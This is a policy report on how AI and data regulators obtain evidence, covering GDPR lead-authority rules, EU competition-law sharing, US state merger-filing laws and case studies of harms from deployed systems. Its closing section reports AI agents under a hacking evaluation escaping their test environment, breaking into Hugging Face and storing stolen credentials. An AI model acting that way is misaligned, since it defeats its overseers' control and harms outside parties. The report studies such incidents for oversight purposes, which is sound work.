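Companies can lengthen such disputes too. Meta's own challenges to the same three EDPB decisions were still pending when the EDPB published its report. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal* reports that in February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned an order that had dismissed WhatsApp's challenge to an earlier EDPB decision as inadmissible. Other companies will probably challenge EDPB decisions in the same way.

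### When another authority can act alone

Belgium's authority had gone to court to stop Facebook tracking people through cookies and similar tools. In June 2021, in Case C-645/19, the Court of Justice held that an authority other than the lead can bring such a case only if the GDPR gives it the competence to act and it follows the cooperation procedures. The Court also held that the lead authority can't ignore the other authorities' views.

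A judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, lists the exceptions that allow an authority other than the lead to act. It can do so if the matter is local to its own country, if the matter urgently requires provisional measures, or if the lead authority decides not to handle the case. For the last exception, the Rome court cites the Court of Justice's ruling in C-645/19. Court of Justice rulings cannot be appealed, and the Rome court treated this one as good law.

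These exceptions help little when the lead authority accepts a case but investigates it narrowly or slowly. One option is for another authority to send it a formal request for mutual assistance. If the lead authority doesn't answer within a month, the requesting authority can take provisional measures in its own country without separately proving urgency. Informal requests don't give it this power, so authorities that prefer them lose some leverage.

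### The case for a lead authority

A company can't easily comply with conflicting orders about a single service. One lead authority gives it a single decision that applies across Europe, and gives people in different countries the same protection. A fixed rule also reduces the risk that two authorities both claim a case or that neither does. The Tribunale di Roma, drawing on a 2019 EDPB opinion, adds that the deciding authority is more likely to be able to enforce its decision because the company has an office on its territory.

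Ireland has used its powers against large companies. In 2025 it imposed four fines totalling about €531 million, roughly 46% of the value of all GDPR fines that year. Nearly all of the €531 million came from one decision about TikTok's data transfers. According to PPC Land, the privacy group noyb claimed in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, with billions still under appeal. Slow collection weakens the deterrent, but it doesn't show that Ireland failed to find violations.

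Authorities can also achieve little when they don't depend on a lead authority. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, conducted 244 inspections and issued two fines. It blames a paper-based procedure and a shortage of legal specialists. Abolishing the one-stop-shop would give an authority like this more companies to investigate without giving it more staff.

In its reply to the Commission's report, the EDPB also maintained that authorities already exchange information at an early stage, but the EU still passed a law requiring them to do so.

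### What changes in April 2027

According to Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints* (2025), Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. Its cooperation rules cover only complaints lodged and investigations opened after that date, so older cases will continue under the old procedure.

The main change for evidence is in Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The lead authority must add its requests for information, the documents it gets in reply, its legal analysis and its preliminary findings to the case's electronic cooperation file within one week of each becoming available. The other authorities will be able to open the file remotely, so they won't have to guess which documents to request.

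Within three months of confirming its role, the lead authority must also send a summary of the main facts and the questions it plans to investigate. The other authorities normally have four weeks to comment. If they can't all agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent decision. The dispute over Meta's sensitive data would arise in the first year under this procedure, rather than after a draft decision. The procedure doesn't cover investigations the lead authority starts on its own initiative.

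Earlier involvement also means that the other authorities generally can't object to the scope later if they don't comment on it in time. There are exceptions, such as when new evidence reveals a significant risk to people's rights. In the hiring case, the Spanish authority might have to suggest investigating graduation years within four weeks, before anyone has told it that the tool uses them.

The regulation sets these limits for a case that begins with a complaint:

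| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The authority that received the complaint sends it to the presumed lead authority | Six weeks |
| The lead authority confirms its role | Six weeks |
| The lead authority sends its summary of key issues | Three months after confirming its role |
| The lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months after confirming its role, or up to 27 with an extension |

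A draft decision could therefore arrive two and a half years after the complaint without breaking any of these limits. The summary would arrive just under six months after the complaint. By then, an employer such as the supermarket might have deleted the logs from when the applicant was rejected. In simpler cases, the limit for the draft is 12 months.

Missing a deadline doesn't invalidate a decision, so a company can't escape a fine because its regulator was late, but the regulator is also under less pressure to finish on time. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country, and the law presumes that they are urgent. On the wording of Article 12, this presumption doesn't apply if the lead authority misses the 15-month limit without extending it.

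From 2027 the EDPB will also have to publish the average duration of completed cases, which will help to measure delay but won't show what an investigation left out.

### ChatGPT before and after it had a lead authority

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no European office and therefore no lead authority. On 20 March 2023 a fault allowed some users to see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, after press reports of the breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

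The Garante also demanded information directly from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's account in the Tribunale di Roma's judgment, the company received requests on 4 April and 6 October 2023 and answered each 45 days later. On 11 April 2023, the Garante suspended the ban and ordered changes, including a public information campaign. In January 2024, it formally accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR.

On 15 February 2024 Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment and became the lead authority. That changed what each regulator could do:

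| Power over OpenAI | Italy before 15 February 2024 | Italy afterwards | Ireland afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get information | Directly from OpenAI | Normally through Ireland | Directly from OpenAI |
| Restrict processing | Yes, in Italy | Urgently, for up to three months | Yes, across Europe |
| Impose a fine | Yes | Only under an exception | Yes, after consulting the others |

The Garante sent Ireland its evidence on the violations it considered continuing, but kept the cases on those it considered complete before that date. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices and to the company's failure to run the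 earlier campaign.

The Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court relied on the EDPB's 2019 opinion, under which a pending case moves to a new lead authority if one becomes competent before a final decision. It accepted that Italy had started its case lawfully, but held that Italy should have transferred the case to Ireland in February 2024. It didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) argues that the result still amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. The annulled decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), is no longer on the Garante's website, where a notice describes the removal as temporary.

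Italy therefore had evidence but lost the power to punish. Overseers that depend on another agency for evidence usually have the opposite problem. Ireland could still use what Italy collected. None of the three inquiries the DPC announced in 2025 concerned OpenAI, though one was about X's use of Europeans' data to train AI models. An authority can supervise a company without opening a formal inquiry, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that Ireland dropped the matter.

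The ruling also lets a company from outside Europe change its regulator mid-case by setting up a European office before the final decision. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the breach and six days before Italy's ban, according to PPC Land. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and a company expanding in Europe would have ordinary reasons to open an office there.

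One case can't establish that direct access worked and that the one-stop-shop then undid it. The breach was public, so Italy didn't need privileged evidence to notice it. Italy had also collected most of its evidence before Ireland took over, so the case doesn't show how well Italy would have done if it had depended on Ireland from the start. And because no court has ruled on the alleged violations, we don't know whether the findings Italy reached so quickly were correct.

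Authorities in the other European countries had the same direct powers over OpenAI for more than 14 months. Several opened investigations and later sent their files to Ireland, but only Italy reached a final decision. Direct access let a determined regulator act within days, but most regulators that had it did not impose a penalty.

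## How do competition authorities share evidence, and what can they not share?

European competition authorities can demand evidence directly from companies and pass confidential evidence to one another. An AI overseer that wants both its own access and another agency's help could learn a lot from them. But these authorities all enforce the same law, and the rules that let them share evidence with each other allow little sharing with anyone else. In the United States, federal agencies can't show state officials the merger filings they receive, so three states have passed laws that make companies send the state a copy.

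### Many authorities enforcing one law

The EU treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition, such as price-fixing, and abuses of a dominant market position. Since May 2004, the European Commission and the national competition authorities have both enforced these rules under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003). The Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004) calls this arrangement "parallel competences". Together, the Commission and the national authorities form the European Competition Network.

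Suppose the software company in the hiring case, whose office is in Dublin, secretly agrees with a rival to charge supermarkets in Spain the same price. Spain's competition authority can investigate and fine the companies without waiting for a lead authority. It has direct access with notice to another agency, because it must tell the Commission about the case but doesn't need the Commission's approval.

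The Commission can take over the case by opening its own proceedings, after which national authorities can no longer apply EU competition law to it. If the Spanish authority is already acting on the case, the Commission must consult it first.

National authorities sometimes act faster than the Commission. AKD's *Newsletter Competition March* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Commission sent a company objections covering the whole European Economic Area except Italy, because Italy's authority had already imposed interim measures in December. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, by contrast, a national authority usually needs an exception to act first.

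Some exchanges in the network are duties and others are optional:

| Article of Regulation 1/2003 | Who gets what | Duty or choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11(2) | National authorities get the most important documents in a Commission case, and others they need on request | Duty |
| 11(3) | The Commission gets notice of a new national case | Duty, before the first formal investigative step or without delay after it |
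| 11(4) | The Commission gets a summary of the case and the planned decision | Duty, at least 30 days before the decision |
| 12(1) | Any authority gets evidence from another, including confidential evidence | Choice |
| 18(5) | The national authorities most concerned get a copy of the Commission's request to a company | Duty, without delay |
| 22(1) | A national authority gets an inspection in another country | Choice |
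| 22(2) | The Commission gets an inspection by a national authority | Duty |

### Inspections for another authority

The Spanish authority will probably want the software company's emails, which are in Dublin. Article 22 lets the Irish authority search the company's office on Spain's behalf, using its powers under Irish law, but doesn't oblige it to. Each authority in the network can therefore collect evidence directly in its own country but relies on the goodwill of other authorities for evidence abroad.

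The Commission is in a stronger position because it can order an inspection anywhere in the EU after consulting the local authority, without needing that authority's consent. Local officials must actively help the inspectors if the Commission asks. If the company resists, the member state must provide assistance, including from the police where appropriate.

Some countries require a judge to authorise the use of force in an inspection. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Commission's file. Searching a manager's home is more intrusive, so the Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that relevant business records are there, and a judge must always approve the search in advance. In both cases, a court applies the test, rather than another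 agency with its own reasons to refuse.

An authority can also meet the test for an ordinary inspection without already having a company's secrets. The European Commission's competition report for 2025 describes a July 2025 ruling in which the EU's General Court largely upheld the Commission's inspection of the tyre maker Michelin. The Commission had based the inspection only on public information, namely what companies told investors on earnings calls. The court annulled the inspection decision for an earlier period because the Commission lacked serious enough signs of wrongdoing in those years. The FDIC, by contrast, could get access to Washington Mutual only by showing a level of risk that it needed the bank's files to establish.

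### Twenty years of results

From 2004 to 2024 the network's members adopted more than 1,650 decisions, over 85% of them by national authorities, according to Risk & Compliance Platform Europe's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*. The Commission adopted 225 and imposed fines of more than €42 billion, of which the EU courts have upheld about €37 billion. The Commission estimates that its interventions saved customers €50 billion to €87 billion from 2012 to 2021 (EU Reporter, *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*, 2024).

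In 2025 the network's members opened 154 investigations, sent the Commission 71 planned national decisions and held 37 meetings. The Commission and several national authorities also had their data scientists work together on ways to detect violations.

These figures make it hard to argue that parallel powers lead to chaos. A single authority handling every case would have had to adopt about seven times as many decisions as the Commission did. But the figures don't show how many violations the authorities missed, or how often one authority asked another for evidence and didn't get it. The Commission was also evaluating a system that it helps to run. For the evaluation's support study, researchers interviewed more than 250 outside and in-house lawyers, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. These lawyers know well how an investigation burdens a company, but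 they are unlikely to volunteer that a client broke the rules without being caught.

Parallel powers cause some duplication. After several authorities had investigated hotel booking sites, the network set up an early warning system for cases that raise new issues. Members used it 65 times between 2016 and the 2024 evaluation, according to Linklaters' *Evaluating EU antitrust procedures* (2024). The evaluators also warned that telling the whole network about a case "may undermine the outcome of an investigation". A surprise inspection, for example, only works if the company doesn't hear about it first.

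In a call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) described the experience of parallel enforcement as "overwhelmingly positive" but open to improvement. It planned to propose revising Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

### Limits on later use

Suppose the Irish authority searches the software company's office and sends emails it finds there to the Spanish authority. The Spanish authority can use them as evidence of price-fixing, even if they are confidential. But under Article 12, it can use them only to apply competition law, and only in relation to the subject for which the Irish authority collected them. If the emails also suggest that the company abused a dominant position to drive out a third firm, the Spanish authority can't use them to prove that.

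Extra limits apply when an authority uses exchanged evidence to penalise an individual, such as a manager. It can do so if the sending country has similar penalties for the same kind of violation. If not, the sending authority must have collected the evidence with as much protection for the individual's rights of defence as the receiving country would provide, and even then the receiving authority can't use it to impose a prison sentence.

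Suppose one of the emails has a spreadsheet attached that shows the gap in the hiring tool's pass rates. The equality body needs that spreadsheet, but Article 28 lets the authorities use the information only for the purpose for which they acquired it, and binds their officials to professional secrecy. The Spanish authority would therefore have evidence of age discrimination that it could not simply give to the equality body.

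Companies have a reasonable argument for this rule. An inspector looking for a cartel can copy many records, and if every other regulator could then read them, a narrow investigation would become a general search. The rule also makes sharing within the network easier to accept, because a company knows roughly what will happen to its documents. But it disadvantages overseers outside the network, who may never learn that the evidence exists.

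### Why confessions get special protection

Cartels are secret, so authorities reward members that report them. Under leniency programmes, a company that confesses can escape its fine or have it reduced. Its statement is a detailed admission of wrongdoing that the cartel's customers would like to use to claim compensation, but EU law doesn't let them see it. Freshfields' *ECJ ruling on leniency statements* (2025) describes a conflict between the authorities' need for companies to keep cooperating and the EU's aims of transparency and compensation for victims.

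Case C-2/23 concerned the limits of this protection. Austria's prosecutors for economic crime and corruption had asked the country's competition authority for a case file (Wolters Kluwer, *The Scope of Application of EU Competition Law*). On 30 October 2025, the Court of Justice held that EU law permits such transfers, including of leniency statements, provided that they don't jeopardise leniency programmes as a way to detect cartels (CJEU (2025)).

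The Court ruled that people under criminal investigation may see a leniency statement if they need it for their defence, even if another company wrote it, but that victims may not, even when they take part in the criminal proceedings. The protection covers only the statement itself and not the documents a company submits to explain or prove it, so an email from the time of the cartel doesn't become protected just because the company attached it.

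This distinction is sensible because the company might not have written the confession if the authority hadn't promised it something in return, whereas the email already existed and an inspector could have found it.

### Would wider sharing stop companies confessing?

An example with invented numbers helps to test this argument. Suppose a cartel member faces a fine of €100 million, and its customers have lost €60 million. If the authority proves the cartel, the customers have a 40% chance of recovering their losses in court without the confession and a 90% chance with it. The company's expected damages are then €24 million without the confession and €54 million with it.

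If the company keeps quiet, the authority has a 25% chance of catching it. If caught, the company would pay the €100 million fine and expect to lose €24 million to its customers, so the expected cost of silence is 25% of €124 million, or €31 million. If it confesses first, it avoids the fine but still faces its customers' claims. It can expect those to cost €24 million if customers can't use its statement and €54 million if they can, so confessing saves it money only if they can't.

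So sharing can discourage companies from confessing, but only if the recipient can use the confession against them. If a second authority reads the statement but can't penalise the company based on it, confessing is no riskier for the company than before.

Sharing might even produce more confessions, because a company has more reason to confess when its cartel is likely to be found. If exchanging evidence raised the authorities' chance of catching the cartel from 25% to 50%, silence would cost the company €62 million, and it would do better to confess even if its customers could read the statement.

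The Austrian case could provide some evidence on whether prosecutors' access deters companies from applying for leniency. If it does, applications should fall in Austria after October 2025 compared with countries whose prosecutors don't ask for these files. A fall could also mean that there were fewer cartels to confess, so researchers would need to look at several years and several countries.

Authorities also protect informants. In April 2025 the General Court upheld the Commission's right to keep its sources and methods secret at the inspection stage of an investigation into perfume ingredients. The ruling supports withholding a whistleblower's name for a time, but not withholding everything the whistleblower revealed.

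### When a competition case depends on privacy law

The network's rules cover cooperation among competition authorities. Meta v Bundeskartellamt (Case C-252/21) concerns what happens when a competition authority needs to judge a question that belongs to another regulator.

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that Facebook had abused its dominant position through the terms on which it collected and combined users' data, partly because it considered those terms inconsistent with the GDPR. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, argued that a competition authority had no power to decide whether the terms complied with the GDPR.

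In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. But the EU treaties require it to cooperate sincerely with data protection authorities. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) explains that the competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling.

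According to the text of the judgment (CJEU), the competition authority must consult the data protection authorities and seek their cooperation in three situations:

- it has doubts about the scope of an earlier decision;
- those authorities are examining the same or similar terms at that moment;
- they have no investigation or decision, but the competition authority thinks the terms are inconsistent with the GDPR.

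A competition authority consults other authorities to settle its doubts or find out whether it should wait for their decision. They have a duty to answer, but if they don't object, or don't send "any reply within a reasonable time", the competition authority may continue its own investigation.

In Meta, the Court did not set a number of days for the other agency to object. A fixed limit would be clearer, but its merits depend heavily on who is harmed when an agency misses it. Italian law gave the competition authority 90 days to start proceedings after it learned the essential facts, and annulled its final decision if it started late, so the agency's delay could let the company escape. In January 2025 the Court ruled that EU law precludes such a limit in a case of that kind. Under Meta, an agency that stays silent only loses its chance to object.

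A commentary on *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* suggests that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission when it enforces competition law. The ruling might therefore matter for many cases beyond those of national authorities.

A rule that lets an authority continue its investigation when another agency doesn't answer would help an equality body much less. The Bundeskartellamt could investigate Meta directly, so it needed only permission to continue. If a market surveillance authority doesn't answer the equality body's request for the supermarket's logs, the equality body may be free to continue its investigation but still won't have the logs. To help an overseer with routed access, a similar rule would have to let the overseer go directly to the company when the gatekeeper doesn't answer.

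### American merger filings

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies planning a large merger to file details with the federal competition agencies and wait before completing the deal. Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can also challenge mergers in court. But they can't get the federal filings unless the companies consent, according to Stinson LLP's *California Becomes Third State to Adopt "Baby HSR" Act* (2026).

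Companies often have reasons to consent to evidence sharing, since a state that is left out might start its own investigation and delay the deal. But the company with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse, and a state may not know that there is evidence to ask for.

In 2024 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, proposed a remedy. Under its model law, a company that files a pre-merger notification with the federal agencies must send a copy to the state attorney general if its principal place of business is in the state or its annual sales there are at least 20% of the federal filing threshold. For 2026 the sales figure is $26.78 million, based on a federal threshold of $133.9 million, according to Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026).

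Washington's version took effect on 27 July 2025 and Colorado's on 6 August 2025 (Morgan Lewis' *Mini-HSR Acts Take Effect in Washington and Colorado* (2025)). California's governor signed a third on 10 February 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of April 2026, no other state had a general law of this kind, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Golden State Goes HSR* (2026). A similar bill had passed one chamber of Indiana's legislature by March 2026.

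Whether a state receives a copy depends on the company's address and sales, so the state doesn't have to suspect anything first. Complying takes companies little work, because they have already prepared the form. The state laws add no waiting period (Paul Weiss, 2026), so a state that wants to stop a merger still has to act quickly.

The copies are strictly confidential. California's attorney general may not reveal even that a filing exists, but may share it with the federal agencies and with states that have an equivalent law and comparable confidentiality rules. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, after a written warning and three business days to comply (Mondaq's *California Enacts Mini-HSR Law, Joining Washington and Colorado*). States that adopt the law can share filings with one another, which gives other states a reason to adopt it too.

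Washington's and Colorado's laws are recent, and merger challenges can take a long time, so it is too early to judge whether states now stop harmful mergers they would otherwise have missed. The laws also don't cover deals too small to need a federal filing. Washington goes slightly further than the model law in healthcare, requiring a copy of the federal filing from any provider that makes one and does business in the state.

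### What carries over to AI

Competition authorities have kept their own powers, told each other about cases and exchanged confidential files for two decades without the system breaking down. This weakens the argument that only a single gatekeeper can protect companies from conflicting demands. The example is less relevant to sharing between an equality body and a market surveillance authority, because they enforce different laws. If lawmakers copied the competition network's limit on later use of evidence into AI oversight, they would block the exchange that the equality body needs.

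The argument about confessions applies to only some AI evidence. Technical files and logs will be compulsory for high-risk systems, so companies will have to produce them even if agencies share them. But sharing could discourage companies from producing evidence voluntarily. A software company might test its tool for age bias only as much as the law requires if it expects a claimant's lawyer to read the results.

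Timing is a bigger difference. Competition cases mostly reconstruct what companies did in the past, and an email about prices from 2019 means the same thing when a second authority reads a copy in 2026. The same is true of the hiring tool's logs. But a technical file describes one version of the tool, and may be out of date after the next update. If the equality body received a copy when the tool went on sale, under a rule like those in the American merger laws, it would know that the tool existed, but the copy might not describe the version that rejected the applicants who complained.

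Answering some questions, such as whether the tool gives lower scores to applicants with earlier graduation years, may require testing the working system rather than reading documents. The nearest equivalent in competition law is an inspection on another authority's behalf. An inspector in Dublin can copy a whole folder of emails and let Spain decide later which ones matter, but a tester has to choose the inputs beforehand, so the equality body would need to help design the test. Both agencies would also need the supermarket's version of the tool and its settings, which the company could have changed by the time the test began.

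The Commission has a related problem with digital evidence. It has said that its investigative tools are designed for paper-based investigations, and it discussed preservation orders with companies and other interested parties at a workshop in December 2025. An order to preserve a hiring tool would have to cover the model version, the supermarket's settings and the logs, because without all three nobody could reliably reproduce the tool's result for a particular applicant.

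## How have harms from deployed AI systems come to light?

In most of the five cases below, the people harmed, outside researchers or a company under attack noticed the problem first. None of the cases began with an agency finding a problem by inspecting an AI system. In three of them, the responsible agency could question the organisation directly, but the organisation left out important information. The cases are therefore better evidence about organisations that withhold records than about gatekeepers that refuse to pass them on.

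### The end of the Cruise video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The next day Cruise met officials from the Highway Patrol and from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed them video that ended at the first stop and didn't tell them that the taxi had moved again. Cruise disputed this account. The DMV learned of the later movement only through a "discussion with another government agency". A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),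 the federal road safety regulator. The DMV asked Cruise for the longer video, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's permits on 24 October because it found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The DMV already had direct access to Cruise, but it had no reason to think that the video continued past what it had seen. A standing rule might have helped, such as one requiring a company to hand over everything the car recorded from a minute before a collision until someone takes the car away. The DMV would then have had the whole sequence about ten days earlier. That would not have removed all of the delay, because Cruise's permits remained in force for 22 days after the collision, and the DMV had the full video for the last 11 of them.

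The involvement of a second agency helped most. NHTSA knew about the later movement, so leaving it out of one meeting did not keep it from both regulators. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) notes that the state's utilities commission also had authority over robotaxis. Overlap like this is useful when one agency gets a partial answer, though it looks wasteful the rest of the time. Still, the exchange with NHTSA seems to have been informal, and if the officials hadn't talked, the DMV might have kept relying on the shorter video.

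### Robodebt's missing legal advice

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a bad calculation, known as income averaging, without using machine learning. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those spent on benefits. The government then demanded repayment. From 2016 to 2019, it recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people this way, according to Canberra Daily.

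The decisive evidence was legal advice that cast doubt on whether the plan was lawful. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had this advice in 2014, before the scheme started.

Recipients were the first to notice the harm from Robodebt. So many complained that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation on 10 January 2017, according to the office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The office used its statutory powers to request documents from the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. It specifically asked for legal advice, but the department withheld some of what it had.

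The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later examined how officials had dealt with the Ombudsman. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. The official left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman's first request and knowingly made misleading statements in the reply to the second. Canberra Daily reports that the NACC did not refer the case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

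The Ombudsman's office had doubts even without the missing advice, so the lack of advice doesn't fully explain the failure. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman in early 2017, told the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, that he had doubted what the department told him about the scheme's legality. He also said he should have referred the department to a tribunal. The final version of the Ombudsman's report left out questions about legality that had been in a draft.

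The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found the investigation "did more harm than good", because people who wanted the scheme to continue could use the investigation to defend it against critics. An overseer that publishes a mild report based on incomplete evidence can therefore leave people worse off than if it had never investigated.

The 2014 legal advice would probably have changed the outcome, because it is hard to leave legality out of a report when the government's own lawyers have questioned it in writing. But the Ombudsman's office had already dropped its doubts once and might have done so again. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists the Ombudsman, the lawyers involved, an appeals tribunal and the privacy regulator among the checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

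The Royal Commission recommended giving the Ombudsman another power to obtain information, equivalent to one the Auditor-General has. It also wanted officials to have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, according to government documents published by Right to Know, a freedom of information site.

### What a Dutch daycare centre noticed

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped childcare benefits for thousands of families, many of whom it wrongly suspected of fraud. The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021 (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

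Childcare businesses could see whether similar families were losing their benefits, which a single affected family could not. A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost the benefit, and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records about parents with dual nationality. Both reported this to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), according to DutchNews (2019).

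How strongly the daycare centre's observation suggested discrimination depended on the backgrounds of its other parents. Suppose it had 40 families, half of them with foreign backgrounds, and 19 of the 20 that lost the subsidy came from that half. Chance alone would produce this split about three times in a billion. But if 38 of the 40 families had foreign backgrounds, chance alone would produce 19 out of 20 on average. The agency's report about the official's records was useful because it did not depend on the makeup of the centre's families.

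The AP could demand evidence directly from the tax office, but the office at first denied having a register of people with dual nationality. "We were misled several times," the AP's chairman said, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In July 2020, about 14 months after the press reported its investigation, the AP published its findings that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021.

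An algorithm that used nationality to help classify applicants by risk was only part of the problem. The tax office also used nationality when it assessed applications and looked for organised fraud. According to Enforcement Tracker, it should have deleted the data on dual nationality by January 2014, six and a half years before the AP published its findings.

Direct access worked here, though slowly. An authority that had to accept whatever the tax office first told a gatekeeper would probably have closed the case. But the tax office also kept a secret blacklist of 270,000 people it suspected of tax fraud, some of them children. DutchNews (2021) reports that it used this list from 2013 until 2020, when the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed it. By then the AP had been investigating the same organisation's benefits department for months. It could have demanded the blacklist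 but apparently did not know it existed.

### Grok's images in plain view

Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photo of a real person and get back an image of that person undressed. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

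Users and researchers needed no special access to see that the Grok account on X was creating intimate images of people. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images in them showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reports. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people.

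Several authorities investigated Grok's deepfake images because they raised different legal questions. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, the UK's Information Commissioner, which enforces data protection law, began its own investigation. California's Attorney General opened one in January, and the European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act. None of them had to go through another agency to learn that the images existed.

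Regulators needed X's internal records to find out why the harm had happened. The press has already made a little of this public. Vergnolle notes that Grok's safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. It will be harder for outsiders to find out what regulators learn. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for X's response to its enquiries because the law gives such material an absolute exemption from disclosure.

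The European Commission did have an early clue. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and none of X's three reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok was either part of X's own service or a system related to it. One of the reports also rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. A company that can decide what its risk report covers may leave out the product that most needs attention, but an overseer can notice that a major product is missing and ask why.

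More access would have done little to help detect the harm in this case, because an official with an X account could have tested the tool on their own photo in a few minutes. Acting on the evidence took longer. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom explains that an interim court order to disrupt a service requires about as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom suggests that it be allowed to order interim action itself in urgent cases. The Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026.

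### How two companies traced one attack

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began during testing rather than in ordinary use. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running it.

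The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own agents, but staff did not yet connect it to the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

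On 17 July Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact, but Hugging Face could not identify its attacker and OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI had records of its agents. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report but no obvious reason to question OpenAI. An agency that received reports from both companies might have matched them, but it would have had to act quickly to do so first, because the companies needed only a day after OpenAI's alert to make the connection themselves.

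An agency could have learned more by seeing OpenAI's records before the attack. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. No agency appears to have been looking at those signals. Mission Local reported that California's emergency office later said the hack fell below the threshold in the state's incident-reporting law.

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. It limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

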